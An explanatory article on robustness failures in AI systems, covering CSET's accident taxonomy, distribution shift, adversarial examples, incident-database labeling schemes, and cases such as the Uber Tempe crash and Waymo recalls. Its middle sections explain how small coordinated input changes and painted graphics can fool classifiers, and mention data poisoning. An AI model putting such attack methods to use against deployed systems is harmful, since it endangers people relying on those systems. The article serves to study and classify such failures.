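# Robustness failures as a category of AI accidents and incidents

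## What counts as a robustness failure

A robustness failure occurs when an AI system malfunctions because its inputs or operating conditions are abnormal or unexpected for that system. A medical app may detect a disease accurately in one population but miss it in another. A car's vision software may work well for months and then mistake a printed face for a pedestrian. Such software often fails because its developers' data and tests did not cover the situation, not because it has a bug in the ordinary sense.

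Robustness failures are mainly a machine learning problem. Developers train a machine learning system by letting a program adjust itself until it fits a large set of examples, rather than by writing a rule for each case, and they rely on later cases resembling those examples. Advances such as control theory let engineers validate aircraft and cars to an extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning has no comparable guarantee, according to the overview to *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. In 2021, CSET classed robustness failures as one of three types of AI accident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving deployed AI systems, applies this label to real events.

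### Three types of accident

*AI Accidents*, a brief for policymakers by Arnold and Toner (2021), describes three types of failure. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended, causing surprising behavior or side effects. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates. Arnold and Toner write that unexpected failures "often" fit one of these types, so they do not claim that the types cover every accident.

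The division of AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance is credited to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ortega and Maini set it out in 2018, in the first post on the team's research blog. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot rewarded for collecting dirt might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. It has a robustness problem if it breaks a vase because there were no vases in its training data and it does not understand that they are fragile. Assurance concerns whether a person can understand how the robot chooses its actions and can switch it off safely.

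Part of this division appeared earlier in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents and separates specification problems from robustness problems. Its reason is that an agent that learns from reward has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, since a more robust agent would probably collect more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This argument applies to agents that keep learning. It applies much less to a finished classifier deployed on phones, which doesn't learn from its mistakes unless someone collects them and retrains it.

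Ortega and Maini sorted research under three headings, and in 2021 Arnold and Toner used the same headings to sort accidents. According to Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, DeepMind's account of robustness research covered distribution shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Unsafe exploration means that a system learning by trial and error does harm while it tries things out. Arnold and Toner's robustness category has no counterpart to it, and it would fit their definition badly, because a robot that breaks something while experimenting may have received normal inputs. Accident categories also need more precise definitions than research areas do, because people have to use them to decide whether a particular event counts.

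### CSET's different wordings

CSET has described robustness in at least three ways. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of how the European Union's AI Act treats the term, draws a distinction that is useful for comparing them. The distinction is between robustness *of* what (which aspect of performance has to hold up) and robustness *to* what (which disturbances it has to withstand).

Under the 2021 definition, a robust system keeps functioning when it receives "abnormal or unexpected inputs", which can come from sensor faults, garbled data feeds or deliberate trickery. Ordinary error, such as a classifier getting one familiar photograph in fifty wrong, doesn't count as a robustness failure. The definition works only if "abnormal" means abnormal relative to what the developers built and tested the system for. A photograph of dark skin, for example, is abnormal only for a model whose developers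 trained it on pale skin. The need for this reading is even clearer with AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a lack of robustness when an agent handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or has trouble because a database has changed its date format, though no customer would find either input strange.

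CSET's overview describes robustness as a guarantee that a system "continues to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". Under this description, the system must stay safe, but its performance may fall. A delivery robot that stops in heavy snow is therefore robust, even though it has become useless. A shopping site that recommends absurd products after a sudden change in demand has malfunctioned under the 2021 definition, though it has hardly left safe limits. The word "settings" is also a problem, because someone who alters a road sign at a familiar crossing has not created an unfamiliar setting in the everyday sense, yet the next paper in the same CSET series treats such inputs as a major challenge to robustness.

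Toner and Acharya use the broadest wording, describing robustness research as dealing with systems that "seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances". Those circumstances can be familiar, so a model that does badly on a group well represented in its training data would qualify. They divide the field into deliberate attacks and incidental failures, and count data poisoning as an attack. In data poisoning, someone manipulates the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, and the model may then fail on an ordinary input months later. The 2021 definition covers that case only if training examples count as "inputs", which it leaves unclear. The broad wording was not a problem in the 2022 brief, which needed search terms for a literature survey. As a test for accidents, however, it would include nearly any system that performs well on average but badly in some cases.

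More recent definitions still differ. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behavior when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. This definition covers conditions as well as inputs, and it requires someone to have specified in advance what behavior is acceptable. The Royal Society (2026), introducing a journal issue on safety-critical AI, classes withstanding malicious or inadvertent perturbations as security and adapting as robustness. Under that scheme, many of CSET's robustness failures would be security failures. The most workable definition for classifying accidents is the 2021 definition with operating conditions added, judging what is abnormal against the system's own training and testing.

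### Distribution shift

Arnold and Toner write that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in contexts that differ systematically, even if subtly, from those their designers had in mind. This difference is called distribution shift.

Write *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer and *f* for the model. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Let $P_{\text{train}}$ be the probability distribution behind the training examples and $P_{\text{deploy}}$ the distribution behind the cases the model meets in use. Training looks for a model that makes the first of these quantities small, while users experience the second:

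$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{deploy}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the training and deployment distributions are the same, a test on fresh examples from the training source gives a fair estimate of performance in deployment, but if they differ, a small training loss puts no limit on the loss in deployment.

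*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several ways in which operating conditions can differ from training conditions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, as when developers train a camera system on daytime images and operators run it at night. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Concept shift is the hardest to notice from outside because the inputs still look familiar, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes.

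A shift can be as plain as a change in who uses the system. Take a classifier that is 95% accurate on people in group A and 70% accurate on people in group B. If 90% of the cases come from group A, overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%.

Now the developer releases it somewhere with a 40/60 mix:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%.

The error rate has risen from 7.5% to 20%, although the model has not changed. Each person in group B faces the same 30% chance of error as before. The original average hid this weakness because few people in the test belonged to that group. In a population made up entirely of group A, accuracy would instead rise to 95%. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a difference between distributions therefore does not by itself establish a failure. That depends on which cases became more common and how the system handles them.

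Statisticians call this pattern, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change, subpopulation shift. The example took the group accuracies as given. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows how a lopsided training set can produce such a gap. The researchers ran simulations on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two majority groups each supplied 45% of the training examples, and two minority groups each supplied 5%. In the test, all four groups were equally common. Average accuracy across the groups was about 66%, and accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. TabPFN makes each prediction by weighting the labeled examples it is given, so the researchers could measure how much weight fell on each group. For a typical majority case, 97% of the weight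 fell on examples from the case's own group. For a typical minority case, only 23% did, so the model's predictions for small groups were based mostly on examples from other groups.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make the system fail, whereas nobody picks the cases in a distribution shift. CSET's explainer *Robustness and Adversarial Examples*, by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, introduces the idea through ordinary generalization. A neural network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures will probably manage color pictures too, but it cannot correctly identify a fish if it has never encountered one. People can predict both results, but Rudner and Toner warn that people cannot always intuit which inputs will look meaningfully different to a model. Adversarial examples exploit that gap. In the classic case, an image looks unchanged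 to a person but the model assigns it to another class. Despite a decade of work on defenses, all AI classifiers still seem to be susceptible, according to the Royal Society.

The mathematics replaces an average with a worst case. For an input *x* with correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm among all changes no larger than a bound ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

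The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) calls the choice of permitted changes the attack model and builds a training method on the formula. An inner step finds the most damaging permitted change to each example, and an outer step adjusts the model to reduce the resulting loss. Any claim of robustness obtained this way applies only to the changes that the attack model permits. A system that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object.

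Why should tiny changes matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, and assigns a case to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. A particular case scores +0.6. The attacker changes every input by 0.1, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each change moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all of them push the same way, so together they move it by

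1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, so the case is classified differently. The effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays just as small.

The attack works because the changes are coordinated. If the 1,000 changes had the same size but random directions, most would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03, far too little to change the answer. A system can therefore tolerate a noisy camera but fail under an attack whose changes are no larger than the noise. Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues show how much worse worst-case performance can be than average performance. A simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on adversarial versions of them. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, with an average confidence of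 97.6% in those wrong answers. Training on adversarial examples reduced that error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on randomly perturbed digits left it between 86% and 91%.

The linear account is a less certain explanation for deep networks because it assumes that they behave almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing a network's exact output along the line from a normal input to its adversarial version, and found the network more nonlinear in that direction than in random ones. The worked example is correct for linear models and shows how small changes can add up, but it does not settle why deep networks are vulnerable.

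Attacks take up a large share of research on robustness. Toner and Acharya found three clusters of papers on the subject, and the largest by far, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. They left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use it throughout machine learning, and this omission favored that result to some degree.

### The accidents CSET imagined

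By contrast, Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief illustrates robustness failures with six fictional scenarios, only one of which involves an attacker. The scenarios can be grouped by what made the input abnormal.

| Cause | System | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Skin-cancer app | The developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. It often misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die. |
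| Changed conditions | Driverless taxis | The vision software takes Bruce Springsteen's face on bus advertisements for a nearby pedestrian. The taxis brake sharply, causing thousands of collisions. |
| Changed conditions | Missile defense | Unusual glare over the Bering Strait looks like missile launches. The system fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. |
| Corrupted data | Power-plant dispatch | An engineer accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge energy surplus into a public feed. The software shuts down several plants and blacks out a region. |
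| Corrupted data | Chemical-plant controller | A windstorm disrupts the sensors. The controller goes on reading "safe", operators leave the vents open, and chlorine gas escapes. |
| Attack | Military targeting aid | Insurgents paint deceptive graphics on their own vehicles and on school buses. Analysts order strikes on the buses, killing 140 children. |

Arnold and Toner write that most of the scenarios in the brief draw on incidents that have already happened, but their endnotes show that the connection can be loose for these six. The taxi story has the closest precedent, a 2018 case in which a face on a bus advertisement fooled a Chinese AI system. The missile story draws on a Cold War computer error and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, and the blackout story draws on Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018. The skin-cancer app is based on a magazine article warning that such tools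 could fail dark-skinned patients, and the targeting aid is based on research into fooling image classifiers. The endnotes give no source for the chemical plant story. The scenarios show how each mechanism could lead to a disaster, but not how often that happens.

The two cases of corrupted data are useful borderline cases. In the blackout, the world had not changed, and the software may have responded correctly to the data it received, since shutting down plants would have been sensible if there really had been a vast surplus of energy. The larger system failed because it had no check on the feed. The chemical controller likewise had years of good data to draw on but then received bad readings. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* covers both cases because it lists sensor degradation among the natural changes a robust system should withstand and assesses the whole AI-enabled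 system rather than the model alone.

The targeting scenario shows what an attack needs outside the laboratory. RAND, an American research institute, observes that the early attacks, which slightly altered every pixel in an image, are impractical in the physical world because an adversary probably cannot inject noise directly into a remote sensor. The fictional insurgents therefore have to alter the objects in the sensor's view, and they do so with paint. They use a stolen copy of the system's source code to develop graphics that it will reliably misread. Their changes are large and plainly visible from the air. To fit these changes into the worst-case formula, one would have to replace the small bound on every pixel with the set of all patterns that fit on a vehicle's roof.

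## How the AI Incident Database labels robustness failures

CSET also applied its three types to real events through CSETv0, the first complete classification scheme in the AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in July 2021. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) reports that CSET designed the scheme and a changing group of Georgetown students used it to classify incidents. It adds that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, so the database hosts several schemes. Three of them have a label for robustness, and each label covers something different.

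### CSET's two schemes

CSETv0 has a field for causative factors within the AI system, where annotators choose which of the three types, if any, apply to an incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines a robustness failure as a case in which the system "operated unsafely because of features or changes in its environment" or in its inputs. Unlike Arnold and Toner's definition, this one covers operating conditions, but it doesn't require them to be abnormal or unexpected.

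The annotators chose specification for 45 incidents, robustness for 35, "unknown/unclear" for 22 and assurance for 16. The 100 incidents received 118 labels in total, so some have more than one label, and some of the 35 robustness incidents may also have involved another type of problem.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 71* is one of the incidents with only the robustness label. In February 2016 a Google self-driving test car hit the side of a bus at low speed in Mountain View, California, and nobody was hurt. Google explained that the car had made a wrong assumption about where the bus would go. A bus that doesn't give way is not abnormal in a city, so the label fits CSETv0's wording better than Arnold and Toner's. The database can also count several events as one incident. Ten of this record's 27 press reports are about other crashes, mostly one in which a van ran a red light and hit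 a Google car.

Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review the annotations, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The CSETv0 page describes this process for the second edition of the scheme, so it is less certain that all 100 early incidents went through it. The page doesn't give the rate at which two annotators who read the same news stories choose the same cause.

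CSET appears to have dropped the field from its second scheme, CSETv1. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover only selected fields and include none for specification, robustness or assurance. The CSETv1 entry for incident 71 doesn't show one either. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) built the underlying framework around harm. An incident counts only if an entity, such as a person or company, experiences harm, or a reasonable chance of it, as a direct consequence of an AI system's behavior.

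Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the new approach with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. Under CSET's earlier scheme, this would be a robustness failure. In CSETv1, the classification depends on the outcome, even though the technical cause is the same. It is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian and a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. If the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, meaning that harm could plausibly occur in future.

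CSET does not seem to have published a reason for dropping the failure types, but Hoffmann and Frase describe two difficulties that could explain the decision. Developers rarely publish details of how they built their systems, so incident reports often lack technical information. AI can also cause harm without failing, for example when people use it to make deepfake pornography. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann later identified six mechanisms of harm from AIID reports.

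### How GMF works

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy keeps technical causes but asks annotators to record how sure they are. Pittaras and McGregor presented it at a workshop in February 2023 in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, where "open source" means publicly known. Incident reports with analytical findings have long been mandatory in aviation but not in AI, and outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. GMF therefore starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always known, and works toward the cause of failure, which usually takes expert judgment to identify.

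Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method on AIID incident 72. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated the post as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read it before the arrest, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. An annotator would proceed as follows:

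1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, in this case "Translation".
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal. The search finds incident 59, about gender bias in Google Translate, and incident 216, about a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. Gather what specialists know about such systems, including their difficulties with languages for which there is little training data.
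4. Label the likely technology. One report mentions that Facebook had switched to neural machine translation, and the labels are "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning".
5. Search the database again for incidents that involve the same technology.
6. Label the likely causes of failure, here "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

For each label, the annotator attaches a supporting passage from the reports, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label as "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does.

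The supporting passages for incident 72 include a remark that Arabic has many dialects and is particularly difficult for machine translation. None of them describes Facebook's training data, so the two causes are informed guesses. GMF records only technical causes, so it has no label for the police's failure to have an Arabic speaker check the post. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from other fields later. Searches for similar incidents give annotators useful context, but they could also spread an early wrong guess about one translation system to the next.

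In the pilot, PhD-level specialists in machine learning and AI safety annotated 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of all labels as known and the rest as potential.

The known share was probably lower for failure causes than for labels overall. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which about 148 were known and about 49 were goals. If all the goal labels were known, only about 99 of the remaining 255 were, or 39%. Pittaras and McGregor mention three explanations for the large number of causes per incident: failures that really do have several causes, complex systems, and the lack of technical information in reports. The average of nearly four causes may therefore partly reflect annotators listing several plausible candidates.

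The text cited for a label can contain very little evidence for it. In one AI Incident Database record, a security robot fell into an indoor fountain in a Washington office building. The annotator marked "Image Segmentation", a technique for dividing an image into meaningful regions, as a potential technology. The cited passage is a single sentence about the fall that doesn't mention cameras or software.

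### The "Robustness Failure" label

GMF has its own "Robustness Failure" label, but the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page doesn't define it, say how many incidents have it, or list any of them. The page shows only the five most common values in each field. The fifth most common known failure applies to 36 incidents and the fifth most common potential failure to 15, so "Robustness Failure" can apply to no more than that in each field, and possibly to far fewer.

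Several other labels cover similar ground. The meanings below are the usual ones in machine learning, since the page doesn't define individual labels.

| GMF label | Usual meaning | Known incidents | Potential incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | The model does badly on new cases | 68 | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | The training data give a skewed picture of the cases in use | 39 | 25 |
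| Concept Drift | The correct answers change over time | 36 or fewer | 15 or fewer |
| Robustness Failure | The model fails when inputs or conditions change | 36 or fewer | 15 or fewer |

"Generalization Failure" is the most common known cause in the scheme. Adding its total to the total for "Distributional Bias" could count some incidents twice, because the same incident can have both labels.

The GMF label "Robustness Failure" is narrower than CSET's category because CSET groups these cases by the circumstances in which the system fails, while GMF splits them by technical cause. In CSET's skin-cancer app example, a GMF annotator could label the app's errors on dark skin "Generalization Failure", "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Dataset" without using "Robustness Failure". Annotators can also add new labels, and no parent category groups the related ones, so a search for "Robustness Failure"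 would miss many incidents that CSET would include.

Searching for "Generalization Failure" instead would also return cases that aren't robustness failures. A model can do badly on new cases of a familiar kind, for instance because its developers had too few examples. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) separates failures caused by a lack of reliability from those caused by a lack of robustness. The GMF label seems broad enough to include both.

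### Newer classifications

More recent schemes cover more incidents because software does the labeling. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AI risks from many sources into seven domains with narrower subdomains. Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 253 of 988 incidents (26%) are in this subdomain, more than in any other.

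*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the classifier as a proof of concept. A large language model reads the incident reports and assigns each incident to the MIT categories. The company Arcola AI now runs the system, which, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, has classified 1,600 incidents. The summary accompanying the repository's charts ranks system failures second among the seven domains, behind malicious actors, but gives no updated number for subdomain 7.3.

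The MIT class is broader than robustness because it also includes lack of capability. A system that always performed poorly belongs there even if its surroundings never changed. The classifier assigned 7.3 to the Google car, the security robot and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 381*, in which a self-driving race car drove straight into a wall. Readers can't tell from the label whether an unusual input, an ordinary bug or a generally poor driving system caused the race car's crash.

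The MIT class is narrower in other ways. MIT's taxonomy has separate subdomains for unequal performance across groups and for security vulnerabilities and attacks, and each incident record shows one subdomain. The skin-cancer app would probably go under unequal performance, and CSET's fictional attack on a military targeting aid would probably go under security.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the model's labels agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate, since experts may often disagree about a short news report. Since an earlier copy of the AI Incident Database page, the number of incidents in the domain for system failures has fallen from 270 to 261, while the number for malicious actors has risen from 157 to 283. New incidents can't lower a total, so some of the earlier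 system failures must have changed category or been removed from the data.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents in the capability or robustness class has fallen every year since 2021. This share can fall without AI systems becoming more robust, because it also depends on how many other incidents are reported. Reports about systems that generate video, voices or images have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. If a database gains 50 robustness incidents among 100 reports one year and 50 among 200 the next, the share halves although the number of robustness incidents stays the same.

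The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a separate monitor of AI incidents in the news. It tags events with the AI principles they concern, such as "Robustness & digital security". That tag appears on OECD's *Zoox Recalls 258 Vehicles Over AI Braking Malfunction* (2025), about robotaxis whose unexpected hard braking led to two collisions that injured motorcyclists, and on its *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025).

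The tag also covers much more than malfunctions. In December 2026 the OECD monitor applied it to a story about the risk that hackers could steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from OpenAI and Anthropic, although a thief can copy a model that works perfectly. The Zoox recall also has tags for safety, accountability and transparency, so the robustness tag doesn't identify a single cause. The monitor's entries don't include a total for the tag, and AI generates the explanations of why an event qualifies.

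### Gaps in the data

All these classifications depend heavily on what reaches the press. Daniel Atherton, who writes AIID's roundups of new incidents, told Time that journalists cover only some real incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99% of AIID's reports were in English in March 2023, and the database probably overrepresents newsworthy harms and underrepresents incidents that occur before deployment. McGregor noted in 2021 that people at organizations belonging to the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database, had supplied much of the early data. This helped put companies such as Google and Facebook among the most frequently reported. Google developed the systems in 18 of the 100 CSETv0 incidents.

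These gaps probably affect some robustness failures more than others. A robot in a fountain makes an easy news story, but a diagnostic app that misses cancers in one group of patients may produce no single event for a journalist to report, even if it does far more harm.

The editors' choices also affect the incident counts. Atherton (2026) reports that AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, some of them from older news coverage. The batch included several self-driving vehicle incidents and a cluster of reports from Kosovo. Atherton warns that adding incidents this way can produce pronounced clusters, so a sudden rise in one kind of incident may reflect where the editors looked.

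The databases also don't record how often AI systems work without trouble, so ten reported self-driving crashes could come from a thousand trips or from ten million. Comparing the robustness of two self-driving fleets would require knowing how far each had driven and under what conditions.

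## Real incidents of changed conditions and deliberate manipulation

Crash investigators, unlike most journalists, can obtain a vehicle's logs and the developer's design documents, so road incidents provide some of the best evidence of how robustness failures happen outside the laboratory.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The system drove by itself on routes that Uber had mapped, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and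 Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
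| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software kept mispredicting her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's past positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as either standing still or traveling with the traffic.

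Uber's design also assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. The software could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so the lost tracking history was probably a more direct problem than the missing goal.

Crossing away from a crosswalk is not rare in a city. When Tempe counted people on that stretch of road three months after the crash, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. The crash counts as a robustness failure because such a crossing was abnormal for Uber's software, which had little provision for it. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations.

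The braking rules were a separate problem. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

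By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car needed about 42 meters to stop from 44.6 mph within its ordinary braking limits, with 26 meters covered while the braking built up and 16 meters at full strength. It was still about 50 meters from Herzberg when the system first labeled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at that moment would have let the car stop without triggering the emergency rules. The car lost that time because of the misprediction, and the rules then prevented hard braking that might have reduced the force of the impact.

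The software followed those rules as written, so the problem with them was closer to a specification failure than a robustness failure. That label fits only loosely, because Uber chose the rules knowingly.

The third problem was supervision, an assurance failure in CSET's terms. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators, and it had disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from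 two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported.

The sequence of events is unusually well established, but how much each of the three problems contributed is a matter of judgment. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That is consistent with the log, but it is the company's own claim about a case its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

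### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while a driver remains responsible for the car. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether that software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

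NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the collision. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data labeling may have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

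In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for mileage figures and for data on how well the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also requested all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

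The cause is less certain here than in Tempe. NHTSA writes only that the available data "raise concerns". Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. People also crash when the sun is in their eyes, so a fair test would compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions.

Glare, fog and dust are "relatively common" on the road, according to the July letter, but they are still abnormal conditions for a system whose developers did not prepare it for them. The regulator alleges that the software was defective because it failed to detect that the camera's visibility was poor and warn the driver. The camera's reduced visibility in glare is a robustness problem, while the missing warning is an assurance problem, because without it the driver can't supervise the system properly. If a timely warning had let the driver take over,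 the poor visibility might not have caused a crash.

### Waymo's flooded and closed roads

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the software has to handle unfamiliar conditions itself or avoid them. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it kept cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it worked on a permanent one.

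The car detected the unusual condition correctly but responded badly. CSET's definition of robustness includes this case because it covers malfunctions of the system as a whole when conditions change, not just errors in perception.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is more serious evidence because it continued after a fix. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars entered construction zones 13 times, six in the Phoenix area in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo began updating its software on June 16 to detect and avoid these zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Between October 1 and November 9, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents.

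In one of the autumn incidents, police on a San Francisco freeway were using their vehicles to slow all the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car tried to pass them. Such a slowdown is harder to anticipate than a row of cones. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred the company from its freeways starting November 11 because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

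*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes and still had no final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents. Judging from the number of incidents whether the June update helped would require knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways before and after it.

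The official explanation leaves the type of failure open. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the spring incidents to the cars wrongly prioritizing avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. Failing to recognize the zone is a robustness failure. If a car recognized the zone but gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, its priorities were wrong, which is closer to a specification failure. The report's wording allows for either, or for both in the same incident.

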